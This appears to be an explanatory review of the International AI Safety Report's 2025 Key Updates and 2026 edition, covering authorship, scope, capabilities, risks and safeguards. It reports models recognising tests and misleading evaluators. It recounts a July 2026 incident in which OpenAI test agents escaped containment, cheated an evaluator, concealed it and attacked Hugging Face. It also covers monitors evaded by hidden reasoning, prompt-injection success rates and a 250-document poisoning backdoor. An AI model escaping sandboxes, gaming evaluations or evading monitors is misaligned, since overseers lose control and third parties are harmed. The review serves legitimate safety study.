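# The International AI Safety Report: the Key Updates of 2025 and the 2026 edition

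## How the reports are commissioned, written and reviewed

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, coding and generating images. Each full edition covers what these systems can do, the risks they pose and the techniques for managing those risks. The reports make no policy recommendations. The British government commissions the work, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Around a hundred experts contribute.

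The project began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. According to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page, thirty nations agreed there to build a shared evidence base on the risks of frontier AI through an independent international report. Britain, as host, asked Bengio to deliver it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before a third summit in Paris.

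Three more documents followed within about a year. Two are Key Updates, short reports on selected developments. Bengio introduced them because he thought the field was moving too fast for a single yearly publication. The First Key Update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), appeared on 15 October 2025 and covers capabilities and their implications for risk. The Second Key Update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), appeared on 25 November 2025 and covers technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before India's AI Impact Summit.

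Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change within months, while evidence about their effects on society takes much longer to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime. A literature review can ease the dilemma only by sorting the evidence. Researchers now have solid empirical data on harms from AI-generated media, for example, but for risks that depend on future capabilities they have modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

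### From commission to final text

The secretariat is based mainly in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, with a second team at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In 2025 the UK Government committed to providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home. The 2026 edition still carries Crown copyright and a British ministry's contact address.

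More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French computing research institute. They worked with three chapter leads, four core writers and a larger writing group. Early drafts went to outside specialists in each subject. The team then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel (nominated by countries and international organisations), the Senior Advisers (24 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu), and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers, leads and Chair considered the comments and incorporated them where they thought it appropriate.

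Those two words leave the decision with the people writing the report. The founding rules, in the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), are more explicit and give the Chair final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The panel meets at least twice per report, and the Chair and secretariat try to bring its members to consensus. If they fail, the Chair settles the matter, and members who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. These procedures covered only the first report and its interim version, and the drafters wanted them revised before any further reports. But the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, which officials updated in July 2025 while the second edition was under way, still pointed readers to them.

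No government approves any line of the AI report, unlike the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers, which governments approve line by line.

The panel "provided technical feedback only", and neither the report nor the panel endorses any policy or regulatory approach. The 2026 text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. The first edition and the First Key Update used the stronger wording "does not represent". So nobody can fairly quote a finding as the position of Japan or Kenya just because that country's nominee sat on the panel.

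Government officials were involved with the drafts. The July 2025 panel list in the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* notice includes France's national AI coordinator, an adviser in the European AI Office, the chief scientific adviser of the British ministry that runs the project and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, alongside professors from Brazil, Chile and China. The British government has stated that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the first edition. Taken literally, that is too strong, since Bengio thanked industry and civil society reviewers for making that edition more comprehensive. The statement is more defensible if it means that nobody outside the writing team could impose wording.

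The Chair, Bengio, picks the writers. He has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but his contributors include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, two of the better-known sceptics of such forecasts.

### How much review a Key Update gets

The contributor and acknowledgement pages allow a rough comparison of the three later documents.

| Named in the document | First Key Update | Second Key Update | 2026 edition |
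|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, including leads | 18 | 13 | 33 |
| Senior Advisers | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| Countries on the panel | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Civil society reviewers | none | none | 30 |
| Industry reviewers | none | none | 18 |
| Individual outside commenters | 5 | 3 | 71 |

On paper, the panel and the Senior Advisers backed all three publications, but the outside review was smaller for the Updates, with only eight reviewers. All eight also informally reviewed the 2026 edition.

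The sentence about the panel's technical feedback is identical in all three documents, so it does not show how many members responded, how long they had or whether the Updates went through both rounds of drafts. The lack of a reviewer list also does not prove that no review took place. *Second key update* (2025), a page by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names four Australian civil society and industry contributors whom the Update itself does not credit. However, the department's *International AI safety report 2026* page lists the same four people in nearly identical wording, so this may be standard text copied from one page to the other. More reviewers have probably read a Key Update finding that also appears in the 2026 edition than one that appears only in the Update.

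### The narrower scope of the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, this scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The tables of contents show that the 2026 edition also drops the sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research and development, and adds sections on human autonomy and societal resilience.

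The 2026 edition gives three reasons for its narrower focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. First, the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest, so careful synthesis should be most useful there. Second, the Bletchley Declaration singled out the safety risks of frontier AI. Third, other bodies, including the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, can address the broader concerns. Bengio adds that the change followed extensive consultation.

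The case against the narrower scope starts from the project's own rules, under which reports should aim to be comprehensive about the capabilities and risks of the systems they cover. Bias and privacy problems in general-purpose AI persisted in 2025, and the Bletchley declaration recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as well as frontier safety. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN panel only in February 2026, the month the narrowed edition came out, so for some months the complementary assessment did not exist. The definition is also hard to apply. It includes labour market effects and AI companions but excludes privacy, even though an AI agent with access to someone's accounts raises privacy questions that clearly concern frontier AI.

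The edition's foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, contains a version of the objection. Vaishnaw links AI safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and he calls fair access to computing power and data essential, which is close to the subject of the dropped section on the research divide. He also credits the edition with reviewing the concentration of power, although that topic has no section of its own.

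Others at the Indian summit made related points. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*, Urvashi Aneja, whose Digital Futures Lab was among the edition's civil society reviewers, helped launch a research network there because she and her partners considered the Global South under-represented in AI safety governance. Virginia Dignum and Jeanna Matthews, of the computing society ACM, hosted a session on moving AI safety beyond technical risk, which Digital Watch summarises in *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact*. Remarks by Alondra Nelson, a Senior Adviser to the report, partly address these points. She told the summit that the section on systemic risks shows how manipulation, job loss and the erosion of autonomy compound one another, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*.

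On balance, the narrower scope seems defensible for readers concerned with cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Readers working on discrimination or data protection get less from the 2026 edition than from its predecessor, but the omission of those risks is not a finding that they have shrunk.

### The United States and the claim of international backing

The panel for the first edition had nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The 2026 edition names the same three organisations and 29 of the countries, without the United States. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), also gives the figure of 29. The edition's usual phrase, "over 30 countries and international organisations", is accurate only because it counts the organisations as well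 as the countries.

The United States dropped off the panel list late in the process. Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce was the American nominee for the first edition, Abby Warren of the same department was on the list in July 2025, and both Key Updates still gave the number of countries as 30. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio confirmed to a reporter that the United States had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. The department did not answer a request for comment. Under the 2024 rules, a panel member who disagreed could ask for a footnote, so leaving the list altogether was a stronger step than the rules provided for.

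Nobody outside the US government seems to know whether it objected to the report's content or simply wanted to leave another international undertaking. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* notes that the country had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit a year earlier. Vice President JD Vance told that summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", Axios (2025) reported. But the United States did endorse the declaration of the New Delhi summit, two weeks after the report came out, which suggests it was not retreating from all international efforts. That declaration is voluntary and mostly about access and adoption. The contrast slightly suggests that the United States was uncomfortable with the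 safety framing, though one endorsement is weak evidence.

The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair, describes the report as "backed by" the panel. In practice, each government named an expert who commented on drafts. The absence of the United States is therefore a small scientific loss, since American academics remain prominent among the writers and advisers, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft. The political loss is larger, because the country where most leading AI developers are based is no longer named as a backer. China kept its seat on the panel, but no Chinese company appears among the industry reviewers of the second edition, whereas the Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the first.

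### Checking a claim

An asterisk after a reference number marks a source from an AI company. For example, the Second Key Update says that three leading developers reported adopting stronger protections for their new models, and all three references for this have asterisks. These sources show that the companies described such protections, but to judge whether the protections work, a reader would want a source without an asterisk.

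A source without an asterisk is not necessarily independent of industry. In the 2026 edition's list of example systems, AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of biological molecules, and PaLM-E, a Google robotics model, have no asterisk, perhaps because both papers appeared in peer-reviewed venues.

Each section of the 2026 edition also has a passage on "evidence gaps", which covers what research has yet to establish. These passages are worth reading before quoting a headline finding. For example, the edition describes the harms from AI-generated content in scams and blackmail as well documented, but adds that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited, so it can be cited as evidence that the problem exists but not for its size.

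The 2026 edition draws on evidence "published before December 2025", so by late 2026 even its newest material is about a year old. Writing on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI released test results for its model o3 before the report was published. Bengio therefore added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written.

### What the India summit did with the report

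Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in his foreword that the summit would showcase the report, which it did in side sessions. Bengio gave a keynote on emerging risks at a research symposium on 18 February, where Yann LeCun, a fellow pioneer of deep learning, argued that current systems remain far from human-level intelligence (DQIndia, *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact*, 2026). Bengio also addressed an event on the report at the Canadian embassy, by video link because he was stuck in traffic (Nolan, *Inside India's AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

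The most substantial discussion took place on 20 February, when Bengio, Nelson, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, director of the AI Security Institute, spent an hour on the findings. Bengio called the growing autonomy of AI agents the most important change since 2025. According to the session summary in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), he also suggested adding a layer of "policy options" to the report, in which scientists would lay out possible measures and their likely consequences without choosing among them. That would stretch the rule against recommendations, though perhaps not break it.

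The summit's declaration of 19 February does not mention the report or visibly draw on it. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration with the names of 90 countries and two international organisations. The paragraph on secure and trusted AI recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions, and notes that a deeper understanding of the potential security aspects "remains important".

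## What changed in the findings on capabilities and risks

The January 2025 edition reported that experts disagreed about whether AI capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. The evidence since then has mostly favoured the faster forecasts, so the later documents revised most of the headline findings upward. Some findings changed much more than others, and in a few places the wording changed more than the evidence did.

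### From larger models to reasoning models

Until about 2024, developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and putting more data and computing power into pre-training. In this first stage of training, a model learns general patterns from a large collection of text and other material. According to Bengio, the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year and their datasets about 2.5-fold. He also described a newer approach that lets a trained model use more computation on each problem. After seeing OpenAI's early results for o3, he thought this might overcome some of the earlier limits.

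In October, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) credited many of the year's biggest gains to a newer approach, reinforcement learning after pre-training. The developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, such as a maths question or a program that has to pass tests, and rewards correct solutions. The model learns to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. With more computing power at the time of use, the same model can write longer chains and compare several solutions, which can improve its answers to hard questions.

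Reasoning training works best when answers can be checked, so most of the evidence for it comes from mathematics and programming. Developers added it to pre-training, which still mattered. The four largest training runs up to that point all produced models released in 2025. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that more computing power for initial training continues to improve models, and that the amount used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

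### Test scores and time horizons

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The table below compares the other main gains.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | about 40% (late 2024) | over 60% (mid-2025) | Small and medium-sized problems from real software projects |
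| Humanity's Last Exam | under 5% (models from early 2024) | about 26% (August 2025) | Expert-written questions in over 100 subjects |
| Time horizon at 50% success | 18 minutes | over 2 hours | Length of task, in skilled-human working time |
| Time horizon at 80% success | under 10 minutes | 25 to 30 minutes | The same, at a higher success rate |

There are reasons to be cautious about both test scores. Bengio and colleagues report that models reproduced up to 35% of the text of SWE-bench Verified problems word for word, against 18% for similar tasks from other coding tests, which suggests the models had memorised some of the questions. Bengio and colleagues also cite, but do not discuss, a FutureHouse analysis that found about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam likely to be wrong.

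Time horizons are harder to interpret than test scores. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the system has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the system may finish much sooner.

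The First Key Update and the 2026 edition give different lengths for the tasks AI systems can complete because they use different success rates. The First Key Update reports that systems can complete tasks of over two hours, while the 2026 edition opens with agents that can "reliably complete" some tasks of about half an hour. Section 1.2 of the 2026 edition explains that the best systems reach 50% success on tasks of just over two hours, but 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes (rounded to 30 in section 1.3). Success declines as tasks get longer, so both figures can be true of the same system. "Reliably" here means failing one time in five, which the 2026 edition acknowledges is probably not good enough for unsupervised use in many professions.

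The two-hour figure was already out of date when the 2026 edition appeared. A month earlier, the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) had given a figure of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress remained fast but was becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities kept growing exponentially. The same article puts the doubling time on METR's original chart at four months, compared with seven in the 2026 edition.

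Models did less well on tasks that call for judgment. None of the evaluations that models designed for METR were useful, according to its staff, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America also reports. Sayash Kapoor, one of the sceptics who helped write the 2026 edition, said this did not surprise him.

The report relies heavily on this one line of research. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox, a core writer of the 2026 edition, calls METR's chart a key reference for the report. The edition cites the original study in at least five sections, including the one on loss of control. Yet METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering and, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, leave out messy features of real work such as incomplete information. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the chart to suggest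 that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, a much stronger claim than the data support.

### Performance on real work

The First Key Update reported rising test scores but also some poor results on realistic tasks. In customer service simulations, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks. In a simulated software firm, they completed 30% of 175 tasks. On open-ended web errands such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.

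Studies of productivity found both gains and losses. In experiments at several large companies, developers with AI code completion finished 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most. In a smaller trial by METR, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI, although they believed it was making them faster. They were working on large codebases that they already knew well, where explaining a job to an AI tool may take longer than doing it. Both results can be right for their own settings, but neither measures the general effect of AI on programming, and both concern old tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions new data that METR had collected on how AI speeds up developers.

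In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and practical usefulness the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. METR's November 2026 results also suggest that gains on checkable tasks do not fully carry over to work that requires judgment.

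### Biological weapons

In January 2025, the new evidence on biological risk included one company's decision to raise its rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". Later that year three developers released models with extra safeguards, for slightly different reasons:

- Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge, but it could not rule out that further testing would show this.
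- OpenAI could not rule out that ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 would help novices create biological weapons, and said that it lacked definitive evidence that they could.
- Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think knew enough to trigger an early warning, an alert that comes before the company's critical threshold.

The 2026 edition's summary describes these cases by saying that "multiple developers" could not exclude the possibility that their models would help novices. That fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than Google DeepMind, which made a positive finding, though about a lower threshold.

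"Could not rule out" is a weaker claim than "found". A company that cannot rule out a dangerous capability knows only that its tests are no longer enough to show that the model lacks it. The model may be dangerous, or the tests may be too easy or too unlike real laboratory work. Better tests are hard to develop because research on weapons can breach national security laws or international treaties, so many researchers use harmless stand-in tasks. The releases are good evidence that three companies became more cautious, but only modest evidence that their models would have helped an attacker.

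In one study, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virology experts tested at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. People usually need practical experience to learn this, so the result weakens the argument that AI only repeats what is already on the internet. But even with good troubleshooting advice, an attacker would still need equipment, materials and the skill to carry out the experiments.

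Trials that compare people with and without AI help test more directly whether AI makes it easier to acquire a weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier trials found little or no effect, while a newer one found that models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks meant to stand in for acquiring a weapon. Anthropic published the newer trial, and larger independent trials would be needed to confirm its result. Meanwhile, precautions have become routine. Anthropic now offers its strongest model to the general public only with strong biological and cyber safeguards, and organisations in those fields can apply for a separate version.

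### Cyberattacks

The First Key Update and the 2026 edition describe the same result differently. The First Key Update describes a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system worked through 54 million lines of code, found 77% of the "synthetic" vulnerabilities there and patched 61%. The 2026 executive summary reports that an agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", but Section 2.1.3 of the same edition explains that the organisers had introduced the flaws counted in that percentage. The system also found some flaws that nobody had planted.

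"Synthetic" is therefore correct, and the summary is misleading. The software was real, but nobody could calculate what share of its naturally occurring flaws a system had found, because the total is unknown. The 2026 edition also places the agent in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams, but that ranking probably comes from another contest, since the DARPA finalists all competed with AI systems.

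In this edition, Bengio and colleagues were cautious about what such results meant for real attacks. They knew of no real attack that a general-purpose AI had carried out from start to finish, and they were unsure whether AI had increased the overall scale of attacks. One system finished in the top 3% of a high-school hacking competition but solved nothing in a professional one. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions.

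Less than a year later, both judgments need revising. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another company's systems on their own. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* calls this the first known case of an AI system choosing a target by itself, against its developer's intentions.

The Center for AI Safety has described reports that Iranian and Chinese hacker groups are using AI to launch far more attacks, including on critical infrastructure in the United States and Britain. This is stronger evidence of attackers' growing use of AI than the 2026 edition had, but it does not show how much of any overall rise in attacks is due to AI. That uncertainty was the edition's main reason for caution.

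### Models that recognise tests

If a model can distinguish a safety test from real use, it may behave well only in the test. The key findings of the January 2025 report did not include this problem. In October, Bengio and colleagues reported that "a small number of studies" had documented models identifying tests and producing outputs that misled evaluators. According to the 2026 edition, it had "become more common" for models to distinguish tests from deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

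The October wording refers to the number of studies, whereas the later wording refers to how often models behave this way. The change in tone has some basis, since by 2026 both outside evaluators and developers were regularly seeing leading models recognise tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, wrote in its intermediate reasoning that a task might be a test of whether it would underperform on purpose. Recognising a test is less serious than deceiving the people who run it, and the evidence for deception came mostly from contrived laboratory settings. Even so, models' ability to recognise tests makes their good behaviour in tests less reassuring for every other risk in the report.

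### Loss of control and the Hugging Face incident

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They argued that this would require systems to have sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully and an environment that gave them the opportunity. They concluded that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". Systems could not work alone for long enough, and worrying behaviour had appeared only in basic forms in laboratories, where the models usually failed or researchers caught them.

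Within six months, events at OpenAI cast doubt on that judgment. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

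According to IAPS's timeline, the agents escaped their test environment around 9 July through a previously unknown software flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face held the answers to their test and attacked the company between 11 and 13 July with tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July.

This was not loss of control by the 2026 edition's definition, because people stopped the agents and recovered the systems. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control more broadly, as people being unable to dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The agents come much closer to meeting this definition, since OpenAI was not constraining them at all for several days.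 Even so, the Panel calls the incident a warning of one possible route to loss of control, and does not estimate how likely or how near a severe case might be.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, and the three conditions he says "came together" over the summer closely match the three in the 2026 edition, so the difference does not come from a dispute between rival groups of scientists. He had also given some warning at the Indian summit in February, where, according to Digital Watch, he was worried about agents that have credentials and internet access and interact with one another.

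The edition's conclusion still holds, but only in the narrow sense that nobody has shown that an AI system can withstand determined efforts to shut it down. Several of the reasons behind that conclusion no longer apply, because these agents acted on real companies' systems, sustained an attack over three days and went unnoticed by their own developer for even longer. Quoting the February sentence in late 2026 without mentioning the incident is therefore too reassuring.

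*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) disputes that the agents' goals are the main issue. It argues that the Panel turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery, and so drew attention away from companies' legal liability. It has a point about containment, and the Panel itself concedes that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. But weak containment does not explain why the agents broke the rules and concealed it. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, reached the internet and hacked into companies from internal environments. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported in late August that OpenAI had slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards.

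### Jobs

According to Milmo's (2025) summary, *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the first edition warned that AI's effect on jobs would "likely be profound", especially if agents became highly capable. The later documents reported much smaller effects so far. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues saw little change in overall employment or wages, but cited one study that found a possible decline in employment among young workers in AI-intensive roles.

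By February 2026 the evidence on young workers had grown. Studies from the United States and Denmark still found no link between AI and overall employment. Several others found that since late 2022 employment had fallen for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it held steady or rose for older workers in the same occupations. In Britain, companies highly exposed to AI had slowed hiring, particularly for junior positions. These findings are compatible because young workers in a few occupations make up too small a share of the workforce to change the national total much.

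American data from late 2026 show a similar split on a larger scale. Unemployment was only 4.0% in November, though employers cut 6,000 jobs overall that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. But the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to hires that companies never made, which fits the earlier findings on junior workers. They name AI only as a possible cause, and some of the shortfall may reflect the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom.

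## What changed in the findings on safeguards and risk management

The findings on safeguards changed less than those on capabilities. The Second Key Update of November 2025 described better ways to train and monitor models, and more companies with written safety plans, but said it was unclear how much harm any of this prevented. Chapter 3 of the 2026 edition reaches a similar judgement at greater length.

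The chapter keeps the Update's account of layered safeguards, its chart of attack success rates and its list of 12 companies with safety plans. It leaves out the Update's figures for how few documents can corrupt a model's training (250) and how few examples can undo a safeguard (fewer than 100). Bengio and colleagues add a table of 17 technical safeguards with the known weaknesses of each, a discussion of why competition discourages spending on safety, and a box on the theft of model weights, though they knew of no confirmed public case. They also add a section on societal resilience, which the Update had left to the full edition.

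### Defence-in-depth, layer by layer

No single safeguard for AI is reliable, so developers combine several, an approach known as defence-in-depth. The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where the next slice may stop whatever passes through the holes in one. The Update describes four layers of safeguards.

Developers apply the first safeguards during training. They can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours such as offensive language. Developers also have people rate the model's answers and train it to produce answers that score well. Because people make mistakes and like being agreed with, models trained this way sometimes pander to their users. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and teach it to resist, but this works best against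 attacks they have already thought of.

The second layer applies once the model is part of a product. Filters check requests and answers, monitors read the model's intermediate reasoning, and some agents ask the user to confirm a plan before they act. The 2026 edition also covers sandboxing, which confines an agent so that it cannot directly affect the outside world. A sandboxed agent cannot do tasks that need outside access. Human review is also limited, because nobody can check millions of conversations by hand. Monitoring can become unreliable if developers train a model on what its monitor reports, because the model can learn to hide suspicious reasoning and continue the behaviour.

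The third layer of safeguards applies after release. Watermarks and other markers help people trace AI-generated content, and related tools can show which model produced something or whether one model derives from another. Fairly simple edits can remove or forge many of these marks, and this layer mostly helps investigators after harm has occurred. The fourth layer, societal resilience, is outside the AI system and includes backup systems and stocks of medicine.

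Stacking layers of safeguards helps less when the layers tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1% of attacks, get through all three. But if the same trick tends to work on every layer, attacks that pass the first might pass each later one half the time. Then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, get through, 25 times as many. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference, because each could still miss only 10% of attacks.

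Bengio and colleagues describe the layers of safeguards as independent and compare them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing. The comparison suits accidents better than attacks because, unlike a virus, an attacker can study a safeguard and look for ways around it. The Update cites research in which attackers defeated several layers by designing an attack for each one. Assuming the layers are independent is therefore optimistic when the attacker is skilled.

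Layered safeguards also protect only the models on which companies deploy them. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Manning, one of the 2026 edition's writers, and Alan Chan, one of its informal reviewers, warn that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in internal tests, where filters and monitors built for customers may offer no protection.

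### How often attacks succeed

A prompt injection is an input written to make a model break its rules. Prompt injections are a particular problem for agents because attackers can hide them in emails or web pages that the agents read. According to the Update, skilled attackers given ten tries still succeed about half the time, although the rate has fallen slightly. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 6.7% of the time.

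The figure comes from a chart of developers' reported results for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The chart draws on a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer competition.

| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
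|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Simulated scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |

The two competitions set different tasks, so the similar rates in the last row do not show that security stayed the same. The newer competition tested only attacks hidden in outside material, which had succeeded far more often than direct requests in the earlier one (27.1% against 5.7%). Attackers usually also had to keep the user from noticing, which made success harder. But they could see the whole conversation beforehand, which real attackers rarely can, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

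Models differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular one in 2026, although "half the time" was a fair summary of the 2025 chart. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 and a 59% chance against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

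The choice of attacks matters just as much. Zou and colleagues picked 4,700 of the best attacks from their competition and ran them against 19 models. Within ten tries, the attacks made most models violate their rules in nearly every scenario. A determined attacker with a set of proven methods would succeed at a rate closer to that result than to the competition average. The 2026 edition reprints the chart with slightly different dates and calls the success rate "relatively high", which is vaguer than the Update's wording but easier to defend.

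### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also tamper with a model by planting documents in its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They tried to create a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size, although the largest dataset was over 40 times bigger than the smallest.

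Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* reports that the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. The Update cites the result as evidence that attacks may be getting cheaper relative to defences.

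That goes somewhat beyond the experiment. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they triggered as low-stakes. Leading models can have far more than 13 billion parameters, and an attacker would still have to get the documents past a developer's filters. Even so, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a May survey of security threats, still presents the 250-document finding as the key result on poisoning.

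The AI Security Institute, which houses most of the report's secretariat, took part in this study and helped to run or sponsor both competitions. Much of the report's evidence on attacks comes from research involving its own host, though that does not make the results wrong.

### Open-weight models

Releasing a model's weights removes most of the second layer, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters. Protection then depends mainly on training. One approach, called unlearning, suppresses dangerous knowledge in a finished model. The Update cites several studies in which researchers reversed unlearning by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples.

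Removing dangerous material from the data before training looks more promising. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found this ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later, though it may also remove useful abilities. OpenAI reported that deliberately misused versions of its 2025 open-weight models did not reach its threshold for high capability, but the company ran this test itself.

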